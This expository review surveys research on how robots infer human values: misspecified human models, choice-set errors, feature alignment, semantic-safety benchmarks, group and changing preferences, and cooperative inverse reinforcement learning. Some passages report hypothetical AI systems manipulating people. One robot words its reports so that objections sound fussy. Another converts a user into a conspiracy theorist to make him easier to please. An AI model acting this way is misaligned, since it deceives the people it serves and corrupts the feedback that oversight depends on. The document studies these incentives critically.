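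Research on known biases can make planners more realistic. Skalse and Abate mention methods that account for people's impatience or attitude to risk. In principle, a robot could also learn the planner from data. If researchers set someone a task, they know the goal and can see how the person falls short of it. They then have to assume the person will make the same kinds of mistakes when nobody else knows the goal. Skalse and Abate note that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner and the reward function in two separate steps, but found significant practical difficulties.

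Several kinds of evidence together can make a strange explanation much less plausible. Suppose someone pushes the cup away from the laptop, presses stop when the cup gets too close, and says that the laptop was expensive. If they actually wanted the cup near the laptop, all three signals would have to be misleading. No observation strictly rules this out, but to reject it, the robot only needs to assume that the person was sincere in at least one of them.

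It might also help to know how a person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice decides to call Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his are better. These two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call. An observer who could see that she worked out the odds from the cards, and called because the odds favoured her, would have good reason to think she wanted the money. But the observer would still have to interpret her calculations correctly.

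### If the model of the person is slightly wrong

Any robot's model of how people choose will be wrong to some degree. This error is called *misspecification*. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, compares simulated robots that knew a person's bias with robots that always assumed noisy rationality. Biases sometimes made inference harder and sometimes easier, but these differences were small compared with the harm from using the wrong model. For example, one simulated person could look no more than four steps ahead, so they went to a reward at the bottom of a grid because they couldn't see the one at the top. A robot that assumed they were a noisily rational planner would conclude that the bottom reward couldn't be much smaller than the top one.

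Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a very small error in a robot's model of a person can, in the worst case, make its estimate of the reward function badly wrong. Given any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the robot assumes in every situation, and whose most likely actions are the ones in the demonstrations. The robot's estimate still has a squared error of more than half the largest possible. The construction works by changing the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that the robot saw. For example, a person might favour one precise angle of the cup, to a thousandth of a degree, only if they don't care about the laptop. A robot that treats this angle like any other will miss this evidence about what the person values.

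Real people are unlikely to behave like this. Hong and colleagues therefore add an assumption called *log-concavity*. Roughly, it means that if increasing a weight makes an action less attractive, increasing the weight further won't make the action attractive again. They then prove that:

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the average gap between the model's predicted choices and the person's actual choices in the situations the person gets into, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing probabilities. The number c depends on how strongly the assumption holds. Halving D halves the limit on the error, so under this assumption better models of people do lead to better guarantees.

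Hong and colleagues also derive limits on D for two biases, misjudging how the world works and being too impatient. Both limits grow in proportion to the size of the bias, but they also contain a factor that reaches 10,000 when the discount factors are 0.99. They may therefore guarantee very little in practice, and the experiments are probably more informative.

In some of these experiments, simulated people moved around small grid worlds and either overestimated their control over a slippery floor or cared too much about immediate rewards. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the bias grew. The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the learner had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to allow too little for gravity, and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways.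 The researchers started with a model of near-perfect play, and the estimates improved as they gradually made the model more like the real players. This is encouraging, but the learner had only one number to infer, and a single policy trained on all ten people's games stood in for the human player.

### Which errors a model can absorb

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors each model can tolerate if the robot has unlimited data. A robot that assumes people are always optimal can't tolerate any. If it instead assumes they are noisily rational, it will still find the best behaviour if the person picks the best action more often than any other in each situation, whatever pattern their mistakes follow.

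If the only error is in β, the robot also ranks all other behaviour correctly. Suppose a person takes the cup round the laptop on 88% of trips at one desk, where the long path has length 2, and on 73% of trips at another, where it has length 3. A robot that correctly assumes β = 1 infers the weights (1, 3). A robot that assumes β = 2 infers (0.5, 1.5), which lead to the same routes. The wrong β distorts what the robot learns from a single push, but with unlimited data it only rescales the weights.

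The model is far less tolerant of errors about the discount factor or about how the world responds to actions. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that, however small such an error is, the learned reward function can be almost unrelated to the true one. This overturned their 2022 presumption that a small error in either would make only a small difference to the best behaviour.

This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, whose limit shrinks along with the error in the discount factor, because the two papers allow different reward functions. Suppose the robot uses a discount factor of 0.99, but the person's is 0.98. The terms from potential shaping no longer cancel completely, and 0.01 × Φ(s′) is left over at each step. If Φ is 1,000 in some state, the robot gets 10 extra points for going there, which could easily change its route. Skalse and Abate allow Φ to be any size, so even a tiny error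 can matter. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of weights fits the evidence, which rules out this ambiguity. A robot with four sensible features is probably closer to Hong and colleagues' case, and one that learns its reward function with a large neural network is probably closer to Skalse and Abate's.

Errors about discounting are likely to be common. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, meaning they are most impatient over short delays, while the standard models assume constant impatience. This difference probably matters little for a ten-second coffee delivery, but it could matter much more when people put in effort today for a benefit next month.

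### If the robot is wrong about the options

A robot may understand how people choose but be wrong about what they were choosing from. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the example of a person buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer pack with more peanuts. The person only notices the flashy one, so they buy it. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

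The same thing can happen with the cup. Suppose the person cares about the laptop, but a chair stops them from guiding the arm round it. They can only choose between the short path over the laptop and a slower one that also goes over it, so they choose the short path. If the robot assumes they could have gone round, its belief that they care about the laptop will fall from 0.50 to 0.14, even though they chose the best path available.

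Freedman and colleagues tested errors of this kind in simulated grid worlds with lava. They gave the person and the robot different choice sets, and measured the loss as how much worse the robot did than one that knew the person's real options. When the best option was in both sets, the average loss was close to zero. It was 0.23 when the robot's set contained all the person's options plus a better one. When each set contained options that the other lacked, and only the robot's contained the best one, the average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. The median loss was zero in every condition, so a few very bad cases account for most of the harm. In the worst of these, the person's choice was the worst option in the robot's set, so the robot inferred the reverse of their values.

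Another test used a more realistic misunderstanding. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean "end". The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, and assumed that the person had also considered a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. This one extra path made the robot's belief very inaccurate, and the robot lost 0.67 points as a result.

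Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely. This seems reasonable in general, but it wouldn't have helped with the peanuts, where the robot's mistake was to include an option that the person hadn't noticed. The evidence also comes from simulations, with 24 cases of each type and choice sets drawn at random. A robot can detect from a person's behaviour that its set of options is wrong only if the person does something outside that set.

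### What telling the person can repair

Choice-set errors are probably the easiest of these problems to fix by telling the person what the robot has inferred. If the robot reports that the person doesn't seem to mind the cup passing over the laptop, the person can explain that the chair was in the way. More pushes from the same position would only have repeated the mistake. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could look for choices that seem unrealistic given its list of options and check the list with the person.

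A robot's report of what it has inferred can also reveal that it has someone's values backwards. If the robot says it will carry the cup over the laptop because the person likes that, the person will object. To learn from the objection, the robot has to assume that the person means it. This is still a normative assumption, but a more modest one than a complete theory of how the person plans.

Errors about a person's impatience or beliefs are harder to correct than errors about their values. If the robot puts too low a weight on the laptop, the person can say so, and the robot can raise it. But hardly anyone could tell the robot their discount factor, or notice that the robot had the wrong one. The robot would then keep its faulty model and could misread the next demonstration in the same way.

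If two reward functions lead to the same route, acting out that route won't show the person which one the robot has learned. Displaying the reward function would, but it might cause needless concern. A person may object to a robot getting a point for every step towards the desk, even though it would behave exactly as they want. It would be more useful to show them what the robot would do in another room or on a different floor, but someone would have to choose a place where the two reward functions lead to different behaviour.

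Even if the person agrees with the report, the robot may not have found out what they wanted. Since people's accounts of their values can depend on the order of the questions, they may also depend on how the robot words its report. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a robot trying to maximise a person's reward function can sometimes gain by changing how the person behaves, because some apparent preferences are easier to satisfy than others. A robot could do this through its report, for example by describing its route over the laptop in a way that makes any objection sound fussy. The person might then accept the route, and the robot would treat their agreement as evidence that it had been right about the laptop.

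## How values vary with context, person and time

In the cup example, the robot's list of features included everything the person cared about. The robot only had to find their weights, which were the same on every trip. Outside such examples, the list may be wrong, a feature may matter more in some situations than in others, and people disagree with one another and change their minds.

### Learning with the wrong features

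Suppose a robot's list of features includes the length of the path but not the time the cup spends above the laptop. On 88% of trips, a person takes the long path (length 2) because the short one (length 1) goes over the laptop. The robot can attribute this choice only to length. With β = 1, it infers that the person gains two points for every extra unit of length, a wrong weight caused by the missing feature. It will therefore make pointless detours on desks that have no laptop.

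An irrelevant feature can do similar harm. If the laptop was always on the left of the desk during teaching, and the robot's list of features includes distance from the left edge, the robot may learn to avoid the left side instead of the laptop. Nobody will notice the mistake until someone moves the laptop.

In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) treat both failures as one problem. A *representation* is what a person or robot extracts from everything they sense to do a task. In the cup example, it is the list of features. People base their corrections on their own representation, but the robot interprets those corrections as if they were based on its own. Bobu and colleagues argue that the two representations are unlikely to match by chance, so robots should explicitly learn people's representations as well as the task.

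They set four requirements. A representation should include everything that matters to the person, leave out what doesn't, take little of the person's time to learn, and be understandable. They combine most of this in one score:

alignment = −min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · (number of features in φ_R)

Here φ_R is the robot's list of feature values in a situation and φ_H is the person's. F converts the robot's features into the person's by taking weighted sums, and Σ adds up the squared errors over all situations. The score falls as the error left by the best possible conversion grows, and each feature on the robot's list lowers it by λ.

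For example, suppose a person cares about the cup's tilt and its distance from the laptop. A robot that measures both, but in different units, can convert them perfectly, so it loses only 2λ. If it also records the cup's colour, it loses 3λ. A robot that measures only tilt loses λ for that one feature, but it also has a large error, because no multiple of the tilt gives the distance to the laptop. The formula allows only weighted sums because a more complicated conversion would take more examples to learn, and so more of the person's time. It has no separate term for being understandable because Bobu and colleagues reason that a robot that can convert its features into the person's can use the same conversion to explain itself.

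Their review of more than 100 papers finds a trade-off between structure and human effort. Raw camera images contain all the information a robot might need, but learning from them takes an enormous amount of varied data. A list of named features needs less data and is easy to explain, but someone has to supply the features. Few studies have measured the benefit of using such features. In one, reward functions built on features that people had taught one at a time had one-third the error of those learned from raw observations. This advantage disappeared when the taught features were noisy.

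A person can teach a robot a missing feature with a *feature trace*, by guiding its arm once from a place where the feature is strong, such as just above the laptop, to a place where it is weak. The robot assumes that the feature weakens steadily along the way, so every pair of points on the movement gives it a comparison, and 20 points give it 190. A neural network then learns to score situations consistently with these comparisons, and the robot adds the score to its list of features. This takes little effort, but someone must first realise that a feature is missing. A robot can sometimes help them realise this by asking.

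### When the same feature matters more

Even the right features can mislead a robot that ignores the situation. Suppose a person wants to keep a full cup away from the laptop but doesn't mind where an empty one goes. If the robot knows that length has a weight of 1, it will infer these weights for the time spent above the laptop:

| Trips the robot learns from | Share that go round the laptop | Weight that fits |
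|---|---|---|
| Full cups only | 88% | 3 |
| Empty cups only | 27% | 0 |
| Equal numbers of both, without recording which | 57% | 1.3 |

The weight of 1.3 is wrong for both kinds of cup. It makes the robot carry empty cups around the laptop unnecessarily on this desk, and carry full cups over the laptop on a desk where the path around it has length 3.

The robot could learn a separate reward function for every situation, but this would take a lot of teaching. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, suggest that what changes is often how much a feature matters, while the underlying preference stays the same. A robot can pass freely over a cold stove but should keep its distance from a hot one, and the person wants it to be safe in both cases. Their method therefore adjusts each feature to the situation and leaves the weights alone:

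R(s) = θ₁φ′₁(s) + θ₂φ′₂(s) + … + θₖφ′ₖ(s)

Each φ′ is a *calibrated feature*, which depends on the original feature and on the rest of the situation. When the stove is off, the calibrated stove feature should have the same value at every distance, so that it does not affect the robot's route.

To learn a calibrated feature, the robot shows the person two situations and asks which one respects that feature better. For distance to the laptop, it might show an empty mug and a full mug close to the laptop, and the person would choose the empty one. For distance to the stove, it might show two positions with the stove off, and the person would say they are equal. The robot learns what doesn't matter from these "equal" answers, which count ten times as heavily as the others in training. A small neural network then learns values for the feature that make the person's answers likely under the noisily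 rational formula, with the feature's value in place of the reward.

After learning the features, the robot asks the person which of two situations they prefer overall and uses the answers to find the weights θ. If the person later wants a different balance between speed and safety, the robot only has to relearn the weights.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil across a table. Each situation was described by 23 numbers, and the robot had to learn which of them, such as the heat of the stove or the fullness of the cup, changed how much a feature mattered. With simulated people, it reached the same accuracy as methods that learn from several tasks at once with a tenth as many overall comparisons. After 5 to 10 of these comparisons, it was up to 15% more accurate. The reduction in total questions is smaller, because every method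 had already used 100 questions to learn its representation, although the robot can reuse those answers in later tasks. When all three features depended on the situation, this first stage took 300 questions and the method's advantage was smaller.

Twelve people then taught the robot how close a utensil should come to a person and to a stove, answering 100 questions about each. They rated the calibrated features significantly higher than the original ones, even after 25 questions, and the ratings levelled off after 50. The study shows that people can teach their preferences this way. However, participants judged displays of what the robot had learned, so the study didn't test whether the robot then behaved as they wanted.

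The participants also differed from one another. Six had roughly the same preference for distance to a person, while the other six described five variations. For distance to the stove, seven agreed and the other five each wanted something different. A robot could start from the most common pattern, but it would be wrong for about half of them.

In the simulations, where heat and fullness varied continuously, the method sometimes failed to learn that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off or the cup is empty, which is the kind of case it was designed to handle. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to randomly chosen questions that missed important situations.

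### Language and vision models as readers of context

Asking a hundred questions about each feature is slow, and nobody could ask about every hazard in a home. Models trained on text and images can reduce the need to ask, because they have already learned a lot about what people usually consider dangerous or inappropriate. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use the term *semantic safety* for common-sense rules too numerous to list, such as keeping soft toys off hot stoves and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

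In their approach, a vision-language model receives a picture of the scene, a description of the robot's role, an instruction, and a *constitution*, a list of rules in plain language. The model judges whether the instruction breaks a rule. In one example, a robot chef was told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, rejected the instruction as a fire hazard, cited the relevant rule, and suggested turning off the stove first. The judgment depends on the robot's role as well as the picture. Grasping a chainsaw to cut the leg off a table might be fine for a demolition robot, but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

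To test such judgements, Sermanet and colleagues built a benchmark called ASIMOV from hospital injury reports and from images of homes and offices, to which an image generator added hazards. People voted on whether the instructions were undesirable. The model agreed with people most often, 84.3% of the time, when it used a constitution that a model had generated from data. Agreement was lower with human-written constitutions or with none. Automatic revision raised another constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

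Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, used a harder version of the benchmark to test the leading models of September 2025:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury in a written scene | 92.3% correct, averaged over three leading models |
| Judge whether the risk is severe | 88.7% correct, averaged over the same models |
| Judge how an action affects the risk | 74% correct for the top model |
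| Judge how severe the risk is after the action | 66% correct for the top model |
| Point to objects in an image while obeying the robot's physical limits | Limits broken in 38.6% of cases by the best model and 75% by the worst |

The models recognized danger much better from text than from video. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 scored 27% and 40% lower on videos, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop was smaller. Gemini's estimate of the last moment a robot could prevent an injury was off by 0.75 seconds on average, which could easily make the robot too late to catch a falling cup. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally did worse. All the models obeyed the robot's physical limits better when they had more time to reason.

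Newer models probably do better. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (July 2026) reports significant gains in following safety instructions and behaving safely near people. The model also checks raw video for spills and slips, whereas its predecessor used still images. Developers don't rely on such judgements alone. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system that reasons about safety before acting and has separate low-level controls, such as collision avoidance.

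A constitution suits TVA because people can read and change it. However, agreement with most voters doesn't show what one person wants. A model may be able to identify hot stoves as dangerous, but people in Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' study still disagreed about how much distance a robot should keep.

### When several people want different things

Suppose Alice and Ben share a desk where the way round the laptop has length 3. Alice's weights are 1 for length and 3 for time above the laptop, while Ben's are 1 and 0. Going over the laptop scores −4 for Alice and −1 for Ben, a total of −5. Going round scores −3 for each of them, a total of −6. A robot that adds their scores will carry the cup over the laptop.

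There is a serious theoretical argument for adding. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace it to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that everyone, including the robot, follows the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and that all the people have the same beliefs about what will happen. Suppose also that the robot prefers one option to another whenever everyone else does. The robot's utility for an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

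U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal, because a risk-neutral person who didn't know which of these people they would be should consider each equally likely.

But giving Alice and Ben equal weight means little unless their points are on a common scale. If the robot had recorded Alice's weights as 3 and 9, her best route at each desk would stay the same, but the totals would be −13 for going over the laptop and −12 for going round, so the robot would go round. The robot can't work out the scale of a reward function from best routes, so it needs some other basis for comparing Alice's points with Ben's.

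Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that adding up people's preferences can leave out what matters morally. Most users might enjoy a language model that generates copyrighted stories, but it could still be right to give copyright holders a veto. Similarly, if the laptop belongs to Alice, many people would say that Ben's wish for faster coffee shouldn't decide whether the robot puts the laptop at risk.

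One argument for adding Alice's and Ben's interests together is that the robot has to take one route or the other, so any rule will trade one person's interests against the other's, and a sum at least makes that trade visible. The sum could also give Alice's wishes more weight because she owns the laptop. This works, but the weights then come from a norm about ownership, which the robot can't learn by watching how Alice and Ben carry cups.

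Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI systems in general should have a fixed floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for different values above it. In a shared home, residents might be able to choose the robot's routes but not order it to do something illegal. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge the objection that the floor is itself culturally loaded. Similarly, Sermanet and colleagues avoid recommending one universal constitution because laws and customs differ between places.

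Research on value alignment offers little help with groups. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) surveyed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, and in the published version of the review, McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) report that most of the literature considers alignment between only two agents. They particularly criticise how rarely researchers try to combine several people's utility functions, given how often researchers use such functions to represent values. They add that the method chosen to combine values can favour some people over others, so developers should be open about their choice.

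### When preferences change

One person's preferences at different times can also conflict. Suppose someone carries their cup straight over an old laptop ten times, then buys a new laptop and starts going round it. If the robot assumes that their weights never change, it will take 16 trips round the new laptop for its estimate of the probability that they care about keeping the cup away from the laptop to rise above 50%. (This uses the two hypotheses from the cup example, with even odds at the start and β = 1.) Discounting old evidence would speed this up, but the robot would also lose what it had learned about preferences that hadn't changed.

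A harder problem arises when the machine's own actions change what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by adding a *cognitive state*, θ, to the Markov decision process. θ covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. The machine's actions can change both the world and θ, so someone has to decide which cognitive state's reward function to use to judge the results.

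In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100. If the system shows them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates it at +100 from then on. A system that maximises his reward as he rates it at each step loses 100 points on the first step, breaks even by the second, and is ahead by the third. Converting him is therefore its best plan if it plans at least three steps ahead.

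Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but the same rule works badly for Derek, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate it. A system that follows this rule would persuade him to become a poet and keep encouraging him, even though his new self rates every step at −10.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules:

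| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system can gain by making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The system may lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help them improve on that development |
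| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence on how they develop | The system may be able to do very little |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Harmful influence can still pay off immediately |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that the system could bring about | Often only doing nothing is acceptable |

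The last rule allows a plan only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing:

expected reward of the plan under θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing under θ, for every θ

This would permit a robot to teach someone a skill if they would be glad of it both before and after learning it, but in Bob's case it permits only inaction.

We can't tell good influence from bad by the rewards alone. Suppose we replace the example of showing Bob conspiracy theories with one in which a physiotherapy robot encourages a patient to do exercises that he dislikes at first and later values. The rewards could be the same, but most people would want the robot to encourage him. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story can change people's judgement of a case without changing its mathematics.

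These small invented cases show that a system can have an incentive to change people, but not how often real systems do so. A robot that plans a ten-second delivery has little opportunity to change anyone's values. The risk is greater for a robot that someone lives with for years, especially if it learns from their approval. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through interaction, and that a measure of satisfied preferences can't show whether a system has respected people or shaped what they want.

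Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of which wishes should count, and robots might also find acceptable compromises. For example, someone might ask an assistant to refuse all their future requests for unhealthy food, and later ask it to order a burger. The assistant could remind them of the earlier request and ask what they want to do. This seems better than automatically following either request, though it still lets the later self decide.

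### Whether preferences can stand for values

So far, we have assumed that a reward function can represent what one person wants at one moment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that it can. They criticise what they call the *preferentist* approach to alignment, which represents values as preferences, treats rational choice as maximising the satisfaction of those preferences, and gives AI systems the same goal.

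One of their objections is that a preference shows which option someone thinks is better but not why. Suppose two people keep cups away from a laptop, one because it is borrowed and the other because it is expensive. They could have identical weights for the laptop, but if the robot had to carry a cup over a cheap library book, the first person would object and the second might not mind. The robot needs to know their reasons to predict this difference.

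Another objection is that some options can't be ranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one country should decide the choice, and for many people it wouldn't. A reward function can't represent this because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Li cites research in which about half of the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

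A reward function that scores each moment separately also has trouble with values that extend over time, such as keeping a promise. Returning a book today keeps a promise only if the person said last week that they would return it, so the state has to include that history.

Better features can solve part of this problem. A feature can be any function of the state, so an engineer could add "belongs to someone else" or "was promised by today". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this approach has considerable merit, but they think it oversimplifies concepts such as helpfulness. To judge whether an action is helpful, a robot has to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action contributes to it. Such a feature would be difficult to build, but not necessarily impossible. Options that can't be ranked are a more fundamental problem, because the reward function still combines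 all the features into one number.

One proposed model divides a decision into three stages. A person evaluates the options by several separate standards, tries to weigh these standards against one another in the given context, and then acts on the result. The second stage may leave some options unranked. In that case, a robot using this model could tell the person that the choice is hard and leave it to them, instead of making up a trade-off between the person's values.

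The best defence of reward functions, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept, is that they work in narrow situations without serious dilemmas, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. People in these situations are usually willing to trade one consideration against another, and a reward function can represent the result. Delivering coffee is clearly one of these situations. The objections apply to systems that would use the same reward function across many parts of someone's life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend that a general-purpose assistant instead aim to meet agreed standards for being a good assistant, which would include respecting a person's values and refusing to harm others.

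*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats the criticism and adds that current methods of training language models still treat preferences as uniform and unchanging, even when their designers want to represent many points of view. McKinlay and colleagues found that researchers often use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. They suggest using "values" for the most general of the three, "goals" for values applied to a particular situation, and "preferences" for rankings of the options. Respect for other people's property would be a value, delivering coffee without damaging the laptop would be a goal, and choosing the long path would be a preference. By these definitions, most robots in this literature learn preferences.

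### Alignment as an ongoing process

McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as a continuing process in which people and machines try to express abstract values and put them into practice in many situations. The process must allow for the cognitive limits of both and balance the conflicting demands of different groups. The definition comes from a review of computer science papers up to November 2023. A single researcher classified the material, so another team might have emphasised different things.

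McKinlay and colleagues describe a process with two connected parts. People and machines work out which values matter and what those values require in a given situation. They also look for mismatches and correct them, which the paper calls *calibration*. A mismatch may show that the machine has misunderstood someone, or that the designers have overlooked someone entirely, and the process can then start again.

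Values can change at different speeds. A care robot may need to behave differently with a patient than with a nurse, and to switch as it moves between their rooms. A social media user may want entertainment at first and later decide to protect their mental health. Over generations, societies change how they interpret a value, as they did when people stopped defending their honour by duelling. A robot can handle changes of the first kind with context-dependent features, but for the others it must learn again or its owners must replace it.

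On this view, a TVA robot shouldn't treat a person's agreement with its report as permanent. If the person later makes a correction, the robot has to find out why. Suppose someone pushes a cup away from the laptop after months of not objecting. If the robot was wrong from the start, it should reconsider its old evidence. If the cup is unusually full, it should adjust a feature. If the person has changed their mind, it should keep the old evidence only as a record of what they used to want. Asking would often settle which explanation is right, but McKinlay and colleagues leave open how often a system should check, since frequent checks would demand more of people's attention and could intrude on their privacy.

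## How the approach differs from inverse reinforcement learning

TVA still relies on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), or something like it, to infer what a person wants. They differ mainly in the person's role. In classical IRL, the robot observes a person who acts as if it weren't there. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the person is a partner who can work out what the robot believes and teach it accordingly. In TVA, the person is also meant to teach the robot, but the robot tells them what it believes.

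| | Classical IRL | CIRL | TVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the reward function | The person | The person | The person, though perhaps not in words or numbers |
| Who acts | The person demonstrates, then the robot acts alone | Both, in the same environment | Both, and the person also corrects the robot's reports |
| How the robot models the person | As an expert who ignores the robot | As a partner who may be teaching | Depends on the inference method |
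| How the person models the robot | Not at all | By working out its belief | By reading its report |
| What flows back to the person | Nothing | The robot's actions | The robot's actions and a report of its belief |

McKinlay and colleagues suggest that Sanneman and Shah's view of alignment, as the coordination of two objective functions, probably comes from CIRL.

### A game with one secret

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as:

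M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states, and Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the sets of actions available to the person and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, such as the weights (1, 0) and (1, 3) in the cup example. R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward that both players receive if the true parameters are θ. P₀ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and θ, and γ is the discount factor.

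Both players know P₀, but only the person sees θ. At every step, both see the state, act, and see what the other did. Since they share one reward, the person gains by teaching whenever a better-informed robot would be more useful, and the robot gains by learning. The designer doesn't have to add a bonus for teaching or learning.

Planning for two players with private information is usually very hard, because each has to consider everything the other may have seen. Here the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore replace the players with an imaginary coordinator who doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that says what to do for each possible θ. The person's action is then evidence about θ. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem for a single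 agent who can't see the whole state. Any pair of policies in the game has a counterpart in the POMDP that earns the same reward, and the POMDP has only |S| × |Θ| hidden states.

With 100 arm positions and 10 possible values of θ, there are 1,000 hidden states, which is manageable. The coordinator's choices are harder to manage. If the person has five actions, there are 5¹⁰ possible rules, or nearly ten million. The reduction also assumes that both players can follow a plan they agreed on before the person learned θ, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality.

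### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

Classical IRL assumes that the person is simply doing the task well, so it does not account for deliberate teaching. Watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way for a robot to learn to make it. The person would teach it better by showing it where the spare coffee is and explaining what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this assumption can fail in a game with a learning phase, in which the person demonstrates, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. They prove that during deployment the robot should act on the average θ in its belief. If the person demonstrates as an expert would, the robot's best policy is therefore to run IRL and use the average result. But when the robot follows that policy, the person's best response is sometimes to demonstrate differently from an expert.

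In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts out considering every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. An expert would make two staples. The robot would conclude that θ is below 0.5, take the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

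| The person makes | Worth | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 points on their own items and gains 4.10 on the robot's. Making one of each is the better choice for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. If the robot learns that the person behaves this way, it will infer from "one of each" that θ is in that range and will still make 50 of each, so neither player will have a reason to change.

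The example shows that an expert can be a poor teacher, but the average loss here is small. If every θ is equally likely, teaching changes what the person makes in about 11% of cases and raises the average total from 69 to about 69.3. Teaching matters most for people with nearly even preferences, whom the robot would otherwise badly misread.

The difference was clearer in a simulation in which a person steered a robot around a grid and the robot then had to find its own way from a random position. An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. To produce more instructive demonstrations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the path τ with the highest value of:

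w·φ(τ) − η‖φ_w − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward for the path. The second is a penalty that grows as the path's feature totals φ(τ) move away from φ_w, the totals the robot would expect from someone with weights w. The number η sets how much teaching counts. Paths chosen this way visited several good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, they led to lower regret and more accurate estimates of the reward than expert paths did.

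The simulated teacher knew exactly which algorithm the robot was using, which few real teachers would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still expect experienced users to gradually start giving instructive demonstrations, and they warn designers to plan for this. A robot that treats such a demonstration as ordinary expert behaviour has the wrong model of the person.

### Robots that expect a teacher

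The robot can allow for this by assuming that the person may be teaching. Fisac and colleagues call such a person *pedagogic* and such a robot *pragmatic*, after the way listeners work out what a speaker means from what they chose to say. Their model keeps the noisily rational formula but changes what goes into it:

P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) · b(θ)

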